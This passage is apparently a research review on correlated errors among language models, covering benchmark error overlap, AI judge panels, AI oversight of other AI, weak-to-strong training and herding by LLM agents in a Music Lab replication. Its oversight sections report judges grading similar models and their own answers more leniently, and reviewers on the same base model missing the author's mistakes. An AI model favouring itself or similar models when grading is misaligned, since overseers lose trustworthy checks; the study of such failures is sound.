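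Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. This pattern also depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

### Why the sample of models matters

Allowing for difficulty creates a new problem because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the same answers. If the 40 hard questions all involved tables, and the two models failed on them because both had learned from data with few tables, their answers would look the same as before. Without other models in the sample, researchers using item response theory would classify the questions as hard and find no excess agreement. If the sample also included twenty models that read tables well, the questions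 would no longer look hard, and the pair's joint failures would stand out.

Jo found this effect on HELM. A sample containing only OpenAI's models showed almost no sign of excess agreement, but excess agreement appeared among those same models as Jo added others.

A second test used 57 simple machine-learning models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests looked unrelated when Jo analysed them alone, but excess agreement appeared after Jo added models of other types and 25 artificial models whose errors were independent by design. Finding no excess agreement is therefore weak evidence of independence if all the models in the sample are alike.

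Jo also proves that for any pattern of agreement, some null model can explain it away. Jo assigns each question a hidden type according to which models get it right. With two models, there are four types: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. Within each type, every result is certain, so no correlation remains to be explained. With m models, there are at most 2^m types.

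This only restates the results, so nobody would accept it as an explanation, but it proves that answers alone can never establish excess agreement. The researcher also has to decide which hidden properties count as legitimate explanations. A second theorem shows that as null models become flexible enough to match the data as closely as desired, the remaining correlations shrink to zero. Jo observed this on both leaderboards after allowing for more kinds of ability, up to 64.

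Some null models are still more reasonable than others. Jo recommends choosing several on theoretical grounds, checking whether the conclusions hold under each, and investigating if they don't. On the Hugging Face data, models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in different subjects, and Jo concludes that some monoculture exists there. On HELM, the models differed mainly in overall ability, and Jo could not tell whether they were independent or the sample was too uniform to reveal what they shared.

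### Relying on a vote and replacing a model

Someone who relies on several models' votes can largely ignore this dispute. In the 100-question example, both models are wrong on 15, and a vote between them fails on those 15 whether the cause is difficulty or a shared weakness with tables. The raw correlation is the right measure for this purpose if the test questions resemble those the agents will face.

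The cause matters when replacing one of the models. If the 40 questions are hard for every model, a similar replacement will leave the 15 joint failures unchanged, but if the two models share a weakness, a replacement without it can help. Such a replacement, if it is right 70% of the time on both types of question, would reduce the expected number of joint failures to 9, even though it is no more accurate overall than the model it replaces.

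Accuracy matters as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates its effect from that of correlation. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, this is 0.09 + 0.286 × 0.21 = 0.15. The first part would remain even if the errors were independent.

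Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. They obtained each model's verdict in several ways, including with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation was again lower for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

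By their calculation, correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors, so lowering it by 0.1 would reduce the joint error rate by roughly one percentage point. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. Choosing a model from a different family is therefore a poor substitute for checking how often it is wrong.

### Newer models and numerical answers

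Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a more recent set of 38 models from 20 providers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each model answered the questions in ten benchmarks five times. To estimate how often two models' wrong answers would match by chance, they used the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same questions, which accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. However, they used each model's overall error rate to estimate how often both would be wrong, so differences in difficulty between questions could still look like shared error.

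Without seeing the models' test answers, Tieman and Markou wanted to predict which models would fail together. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' responses together, because responses with similar structure compress better. They then removed the part of the result that came only from the length of the responses and the characters in them.

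Tieman and Markou found that models with less similar responses tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. They also used their measure of response similarity to choose diverse groups of five models. Majority votes in these groups were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% in equally capable groups. They suspect the gain is small partly because the available models differ so little. The strongest models also made very few mistakes on several benchmarks, which left few errors to compare.

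This study doesn't show whether newer models share more errors than 2024 models, because its questions and chance rate differ from those in the earlier studies.

Numerical estimates avoid the problem of tempting options. Difficulty alone can make two models' estimates less accurate, but it should not push them in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of quantities by 15 small models. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when both came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. By the formula for the effective number of votes, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.65. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between other models.

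A correlation of 0.591 between different models is hard to explain by question difficulty. It could come from shared training data, misleading questions, or mistakes in the answer key. A mistake in the key shifts every model's measured error in the same direction.

### Forecasting

Forecasts are useful because they can eventually be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that were resolved between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability that the answer would be yes. A model's error on a question was this probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

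The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some of the events had probably been in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the correlation was 0.78. Spiro puts the effective number of forecasters at about 1.3, but the formula for the effective number of votes gives 1.2.

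Part of this correlation comes from the unpredictability of events. If something had a 70% chance of happening and did not happen, every sensible forecaster made an error in the same direction. The combined forecast of Metaculus users gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Its average squared error was 0.084, compared with about 0.175 for the models. If the users' errors were entirely due to luck, and each model departed from their forecast at random, the models' errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5.

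The measured correlation of 0.77 therefore suggests that the models share errors, but fewer than a reader might first assume. Spiro contrasts it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. That range comes from a 2014 paper that used different questions, so the comparison may be misleading.

All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging the three forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points, which the correlation of 0.77 doesn't reflect. Spiro suggests the models may have inherited such biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users tended to overestimate in the same subject areas as the models, but the comparison covers only five areas, so the resemblance could be chance.

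In Spiro's study, the models were much less accurate than the Metaculus users, but AI forecasting has improved greatly since then. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on a second benchmark, which compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

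The contest scores measure accuracy, so they can't show whether the bots' errors have become less correlated. A group can be accurate even when its members' errors are correlated. For example, two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.77, are both wrong on about 4% of questions, while two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, with independent errors, are both wrong on 9%.

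In the contest, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. Less accurate members can make a team's forecast worse, and their errors do little to offset the other members' errors if the two are correlated.

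## Measurements: panels of AI judges and AI oversight of other AI

Developers need far more text graded than people have time to read. Comparing two chatbots can take thousands of graded answers, and training one takes many more. Simple software grades badly because a correct answer can take many forms. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) checked whether answers contained the reference text, and some models lost marks for writing dates in the British or Canadian style. Many developers therefore use another language model as the grader, or judge.

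A judge can score one answer on a scale, check it against a reference answer, or pick the better of two. In a judge panel, several models grade the same answer, and software combines their grades by majority vote or averaging. The judges don't see each other's grades, so they can't herd, but they can still make the same errors. Developers also use models to check other agents' work and to label training examples for new models. Goel and colleagues call both grading and labelling "AI oversight".

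### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli built a panel of nine models from seven developers, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two short texts and said in one word whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they picked the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these datasets. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common label. On a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers and were scored against a fixed answer key.

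On MNLI, individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes under the Kish formula. The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and with Kohli's estimate for nine independent judges.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best judge | Panel | Independent judges (estimate) |
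| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel beat its best member by two items in a thousand, and an arbitrary rule settled 11 tied votes. On the other three datasets, the best judge outperformed the panel.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items but were wrong on 29 of them, an accuracy of 90.9%. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never have all given the same wrong answer.

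Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. The two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, which fits the earlier finding that accurate models share more errors. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

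### How Kohli calculates the shortfall

To estimate how independent judges would do, Kohli sorts the items into three equal groups by how much the hundred people disagreed. For each group and each correct label, Kohli counts how often each judge gives each answer. A simulation then draws every judge's answer from these frequencies, independently of the other judges, and takes the majority, repeating this 10,000 times per item. On MNLI, the simulated panel is right about 94% of the time and the real one 72%, a shortfall of 22 percentage points.

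The calculation treats items with the same group and correct label as equally hard for a given judge, which is a serious weakness. In the earlier example of easy and deceptive questions, a simulation that put both types in one group would show a shortfall of 18 points, even though the voters share only the questions.

When Kohli divided the items into ten groups instead of three, differences in difficulty explained 13.5% of the shortfall on MNLI, up from 6.8%, and about a third on the dataset where they explained most. Human disagreement is also an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model. If people all agree on an item whose wording misleads every judge, researchers could still disagree about the null model, because the judges' shared error could be called either difficulty or a shared weakness.

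It is also debatable how many of the "errors" are mistakes, since some may be reasonable readings of the text. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. All nine judges were marked wrong on 51 items, 36 of which were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer to those 51 items.

But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 clearer items and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key. The judges also tended to err in the same direction. They wrongly saw a contradiction in 26 of the 51 joint failures, although contradiction was the right label for only about one item in six.

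Kohli reports that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the model panels. Each human panel consists of ten labels per item, drawn at random from the hundred available. The draws are independent by design, so the panels fall short of ten votes only because people split on some items and agree on others. By the Kish formula, this shortfall corresponds to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the dataset. The models' correlations, 0.33 to 0.39, are two to five times as high. The comparison doesn't show how independent nine particular people would be, because drawing labels at random removes any habits that individual annotators share.

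Better ways of combining the votes recovered little of the shortfall. Weighting each judge by its accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors without an answer key, closed 10.5% of the shortfall on AlphaNLI but made the panel worse on MNLI. A third method, which also accounted for the correlations, closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Excluding that unstable method, Kohli estimates that aggregation can recover at most 11% of the shortfall.

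Giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46% of the shortfall on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench, so Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. Finding the best judge requires an answer key, but weighting by accuracy did too.

### Larger panels and the spread of human opinion

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the same three human-labelled datasets. By Kohli's measure, the larger panel was still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes.

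Li and colleagues also measured the panel without assuming that the majority label is right. If 60 people in a hundred choose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, an ideal panel's votes would split in the same proportions. The 32 judges matched the full hundred as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues project that an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people. On a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a somewhat different panel of 32 was equivalent to 1.5 people.

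Marking minority opinions as errors therefore does not fully explain the small effective size of these panels. The figure does vary with the measure. A third measure, based on how many different directions the judges' errors take, gives the same panels an effective size of 4.2 to 6.5 people on the three main datasets. This higher figure is less useful to someone relying on the panel's verdict, because a panel can err in many directions and still be far from human opinion on average.

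Li and colleagues also examined every possible panel of five or seven judges. The most accurate individual judges never made the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with less accurate but less similar judges raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Some of this gain may be luck, because they selected and scored the panels on the same items.

### Why an earlier study favoured panels

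Verga and colleagues found that a panel of three small models (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5) judged answers better than one large model, GPT-4. The AI judges and human graders both compared the answers with a reference. The table shows how well the AI verdicts matched the human ones on three sets of questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

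| Questions | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

Verga and colleagues' panel clearly beat GPT-4, but it was only slightly better than its own best member on two sets and slightly worse on the third. This is compatible with Kohli's results, in which the panel did about as well as its best member, or worse. Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but their main comparison was with GPT-4. Their panel had a larger advantage in a separate test that ranked chatbots, where its scores had a correlation of 0.917 with the public's, compared with 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

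GPT-4 was a surprisingly poor judge on the question sets, perhaps because it used outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with a reference. Adding "don't overthink" to the prompt raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed most of the panel's advantage.

A panel still has two practical advantages. The three small judges together cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4. The best judge also varied by dataset in both studies, and with a panel a developer doesn't need to know which one it is. A panel protects against choosing a bad judge even if its members share many errors, but it protects much less against mistakes that most of them make.

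### Judges that share mistakes with the models they grade

A judge's errors can also correlate with those of the model it is grading, which biases the grades in a predictable direction.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models on the HELM questions. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 55 of the judge's 80, so both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 15, as the average pair did on HELM, the judge marks 9 wrong answers as correct along with the 55 that both got right. The weaker model then scores 64 instead of 60. If the two had chosen their wrong options at random, they would have agreed on about 5 of the 15, and the score would have been about 60.

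The judge scores a stronger model too low. If that model gets 90 questions right, including 75 of the judge's 80, then it and the judge are both wrong on 5 and give the same wrong answer on about 3 of those. It scores 78, which is 12 points too low, and even a perfect model would score only 80. The measured gap between the two models is 14 points instead of the true 30.

Kim and colleagues found that every judge they tested on HELM inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend checking the grades against correct answers for each combination of judge and model, since a single correction for each judge would not account for how its bias varies between models.

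In that study the judge never read the other model's work, so shared answers explain the whole effect. Goel and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which nine judges read free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions and decided, without a reference answer, whether each was right. The models had also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which provided a separate measure of each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge.

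Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, at 51% to 41%. Across all the models, a judge's scores correlated with the models' similarity to it at 0.84 on average. Much of that reflects accuracy, because the more accurate models were also more like the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and generally lower for the larger judges.

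Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after human recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. However, a judge with no preference for similar models will still approve a false answer if it makes the same mistake as the model it grades. The study can't distinguish preference from shared mistakes, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it shows correlation, not causation.

Verga and colleagues tested AI judges on Bamboogle, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Each model that also served as a judge graded its own answers more generously, relative to human graders, than the other judges did. Shared false beliefs are less likely to explain this result, because the judges were given the correct answers. Something else, such as familiar phrasing, probably made them lenient.

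A reviewer that runs on the same base model as the author may therefore be a weak check. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its reports. The reviewer would also have made a mistake in 10% of them, and it misses the agent's mistakes in those reports. If their errors are independent, 1% of reports pass review with a mistake. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do, and if both err on exactly the same reports, the reviewer catches nothing. Real reviewers may do better than this, because checking a solution is often easier than producing it. For example, a reviewer that recalculates a table may find a slip that it would have made as the author.

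### Training a model on another model's labels

Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a developer fine-tunes a small model on a task, has it label new examples, and trains a larger model on those labels. Researchers use this as a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The larger model often ends up more accurate than its teacher.

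Goel and colleagues ran this experiment on 15 language tasks, with four small models as teachers and three larger ones as students. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' 79.2%. Students gained more on tasks where their errors had less in common with the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

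The usual explanation for weak-to-strong training is that the teacher's labels bring out knowledge the larger student model already has. To test whether the student also learns something new, Goel and colleagues trained a second copy of each student on correct labels and looked at the test questions this copy still got wrong. When the teacher was right on one of those questions, the student trained on the teacher's labels was also right 42% of the time. They attribute this to knowledge that passed from teacher to student, though two training runs of the same model can also differ by chance.

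A teacher can't correct mistakes that it shares with its student. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student combining all of the teacher's knowledge with everything that correct labels could bring out would reach 89.2% accuracy, nearly 7 points more than the students achieved. They also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that such gains may become harder to achieve as models improve.

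### Judges that are barely better than chance

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones, which is hard to grade because there is no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time.

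Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%, narrowly above chance. The others scored as low as 41%, and all scored within the range that random guessing could plausibly produce on 92 pairs, roughly 40% to 60%.

Condorcet's theorem gives little reason to expect a panel to fix this. If judges are right half the time on every pair, their majority vote is also right half the time, whatever the size of the panel. A majority vote of nine independent judges as good as Fable 5 would be right 73% of the time, close to the researchers' level, but only if each judge had a 60% chance of being right on every pair. A judge that is reliably wrong on some pairs, like model B in the earlier example, doesn't improve with repeated votes.

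Baig and colleagues found a source of such systematic errors. Each proposal answered a question about safety research, and the models gave too much weight to how well it answered, despite instructions not to. Judging by the models' own justifications, the question drove 42% of their predictions when both proposals answered the same one. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs. A vote among models with the same bias would not have removed it. More reasoning also helped one model, Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

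The benchmark has limits as a test of judgment. Before their discussions, and with low-confidence judgments included, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the answer key depends heavily on which judgments Baig and colleagues kept. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

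## Experiments: recommending songs with earlier recommendations on display

To study herding, researchers let each participant's choice change what later participants see, whereas judges on a panel work separately. The researchers repeat the experiment from the start several times to find out how much of the result was luck. Researchers at Columbia University first did this with people, on a music website called Music Lab.

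### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Each participant saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands and could play as many as they liked. After rating a song from one to five stars, they could download it for free. Participants played fewer than four songs on average, and the median participant played one.

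The site had nine separate copies, or "worlds", and assigned each visitor to one at random. In the independent world, about 1,400 people chose songs without knowing what anyone else had chosen. In each of the eight influence worlds, about 700 people also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. These counts started at zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent world measured its appeal. Since the influence worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, large differences between them had to come from early luck that later visitors amplified.

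Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, songs in the influence worlds appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. In both, they found that visible download counts made hits bigger and harder to predict, and both effects were stronger with the sorted list. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

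Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012) and found that the counts affected which songs visitors played, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

### Why the human cascades corrected themselves

An inferior option can lock in an early lead only if the share of newcomers who choose it is at least as large as its displayed share of earlier choices. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives an example in which only 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group choose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and the displayed share, 55% of its members choose A. With groups of equal size, A's displayed share then falls to 75%, so only 45% of the third group choose it, and the lead continues to shrink.

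Van de Rijt divided the downloads in each Music Lab influence world into an early and a late half, and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the ranking in the independent world. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the late ranking matched the independent one better than the early ranking did. The late match was nearly as close as chance variation in a sample of that size would allow. Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors missed many of the best songs because they couldn't try all 48, while later visitors could use the download counts to find songs that others had liked.

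Partway through the experiment in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the download counts shown to visitors, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the best song recovered. In the later part of the two inverted worlds, van de Rijt counted 75 downloads of the best song and 74 of the worst in one world, and 99 and 58 in the other.

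Human cascades don't always correct themselves. In one experiment, van de Rijt used false counts to show participants that 93% of earlier choices had gone to the less popular answer on each of seven questions. Participants eventually reversed the lead on all seven. When they could choose only an answer that at least one of two randomly drawn predecessors had picked, the less popular answer locked in on two of the seven questions.

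*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) examined 57 questions from three experiments, including van de Rijt's. For each question, it compared how much an option gains when it moves from just behind to just ahead with how much less appealing it is than its rival when the two are equally popular. The less appealing option ended up ahead in at least one run on 27 of the 28 questions where the gain was larger, but on only 5 of the other 29. Whether a cascade corrects itself therefore depends on how strongly people follow a lead compared with how strongly they prefer one option to the other, and the balance may differ for a language model.

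### One agent's turn

Hashemi and colleagues repeated Music Lab in October 2026 with 13 models, running a whole population of agents on each. They had a music generator write 48 new songs because models may have learned from their training data how popular real songs are. The agents read the titles and lyrics but heard no audio.

An agent's instructions begin with a persona, for example a 20-year-old woman from Canada whose favourite genre is folk and who also enjoys jazz. The agent then reads all 48 titles, such as "Moonlight Laundry" and "Cactus in the Rain", each with the number of recommendations it has received, and must pick four. In a second prompt, the agent receives the lyrics and counts for those four songs and must say whether it would recommend each one to others. Every yes adds one to that song's count before the next agent starts. Agents exchange no messages, and each has only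 one turn.

For each model, 1,440 agents in an independent world saw no recommendation counts. Agents in sixteen other worlds, with 720 agents each, saw the counts. In eight of these worlds, the titles appeared in a new random order for every agent, which Hashemi and colleagues call weak influence. In the other eight, which they call strong influence, the most recommended titles came first and the agents were told so. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total.

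### Three measures

All three measures compare how recommendations are distributed among the songs. A song's market share, p, is its fraction of all recommendations in its world.

The first measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, describes how far an influence world has moved from the independent baseline:

D = Σ p_inf(i) × ln(p_inf(i) / p_ind(i))

The sum runs over all 48 songs, and p_inf(i) and p_ind(i) are song i's shares in the influence world and the independent world. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the independent agents spread their recommendations evenly over all 48 songs, and the agents who saw counts spread theirs evenly over only 16, D would be ln 3, or about 1.1. Hashemi and colleagues first add half a recommendation to every song, because a song that no agent recommended in the independent world could otherwise make D infinite.

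Unpredictability, U, measures how much the influence worlds differ. A song's unpredictability is the absolute difference in its market share between two worlds, |p_j(i) − p_k(i)|, averaged over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. U is the average over the 48 songs. Multiplying U by 24 gives the fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to go to different songs to reproduce another world's chart.

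The third measure is van de Rijt's test of self-correction:

Δρ = ρ₂ − ρ₁

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the rank correlations between the songs' recommendation counts in the independent world and their counts in the first and second halves of an influence world. A positive Δρ means later choices were closer to the independent ranking than earlier ones.

Hashemi and colleagues also applied these formulas to the original Music Lab data, with downloads in place of recommendations.

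### How far the agents followed the counts

Showing the counts of earlier recommendations moved every model's population away from its independent baseline. The average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, the average divergence was 1.19, about what would result if recommendations spread evenly over 48 songs narrowed to an even spread over 15.

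Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were less affected. Under strong influence, the eight non-reasoning models diverged 3.2 times as far as the five reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

The non-reasoning models' charts also varied greatly between worlds. Under strong influence their average U was 0.0292, meaning that about 70% of one world's recommendations would have to move to different songs to match another world's. Between random halves of the independent world, the figure was only 7%. In Music Lab's sorted-list experiment, U was 0.0127 by Krumme and colleagues' figures, or about 30%. On average, reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people, but three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) fell just below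 the human level under strong influence.

The ninefold difference in divergence probably exaggerates how much more readily the models herd. D gives a lot of weight to songs that rise from almost no recommendations, and the models' independent choices left more songs in that position. A song that goes from 0.1% of recommendations to 10% adds 0.46 to D, while one that goes from 2% to 10% adds 0.16. Unpredictability doesn't have this problem, and by that measure non-reasoning models were affected a little more than twice as much as people.

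Hashemi and colleagues measured inequality among songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs are equally popular and close to 1 when one song gets everything. In the independent worlds, where agents saw no counts, it averaged 0.446 for the models, compared with 0.187 for people. The agents chose many of the same songs even though they had different ages, countries and favourite genres.

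This concentration was higher for the reasoning models (0.528) than for the others (0.395). Reasoning models may have herded less partly because they started with stronger shared preferences. Which songs happen to be recommended first matters less when agents already agree on what they like.

Among the 13 models, those that scored higher on a general index of AI capability tended to have lower divergence, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Capability itself may not be the reason, because more capable models also tend to differ in size and training. Experiments with only two options have found the opposite relation between capability and majority-following.

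### Early choices and later success

Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether a song's eventual success depended more on its appeal or on early luck. In the table, "appeal" is the correlation between songs' market shares in the influence worlds and their shares in the independent world. "Early choices" is the correlation between songs' shares among the first 30 agents and their shares among all later ones.

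| Population | Appeal, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | Early choices, weak influence | Early choices, strong influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

When influence was strong, early choices were the better predictor for all 13 models. In Gemma's worlds, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the chart for the remaining 690, although the chart was only weakly related to which songs Gemma agents preferred on their own.

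A high correlation with early choices doesn't prove copying, because if agents share a taste, the first 30 will resemble the rest even when nobody can see a count. The gap between the two correlations is better evidence. Under strong influence, it averaged 0.60 for non-reasoning models and 0.19 for reasoning models. The low human figure under weak influence also calls for some caution, because the first 30 people in a Music Lab world made only about 35 downloads in total, with 48 songs to choose from, and a sample that small is a noisy predictor.

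People's choices then moved back toward the independent ranking. In Music Lab, the rank correlation rose by 0.140 from the first half to the second under weak influence, and by 0.085 under strong influence. For the models, the average change under strong influence was close to zero, as some worlds moved toward the independent ranking and others moved away from it. The human worlds were about the same size and most had visibly corrected by the end, though a model's cascade might still correct itself in a longer run.

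One possible reason is that the agents saw the counts both when choosing a song and when judging its lyrics. In Music Lab, a popular song got more plays, but listeners then judged it for themselves, so a bad song with an early lead gained less from each play than a good one. Hashemi and colleagues argue that popularity influenced both steps for the agents, though their measures combine the two and can't show how much each contributed. They found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in every reasoning log they examined.

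*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a simulated social media platform. Popularity was associated with whether an agent responded to posts and how it responded. The strength of the association varied with how much the agents had to read and what behaviour seemed normal on the platform.

### Temperature, position and a larger choice set

Lowering the temperature did little to reduce the role of early luck. When Hashemi and colleagues reran the strong-influence experiment on the eight non-reasoning models at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0, divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, and unpredictability hardly changed.

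When titles were sorted by popularity, agents that simply picked from the top of the list would have seemed to be responding to popularity. The independent worlds, where the order was random, provided a check for this habit. Most models chose about equally often from every position there, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini had a preference for the top, which was modest. People had a much stronger one, so position probably explains more of the human result with sorted lists, and the comparison may understate how much more readily the models followed the counts themselves.

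This assumes that showing counts doesn't make agents pay more attention to the top of the list. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this directly by putting the least popular songs first. In any case, position can't explain the herding under weak influence, where every agent saw the titles in a different random order.

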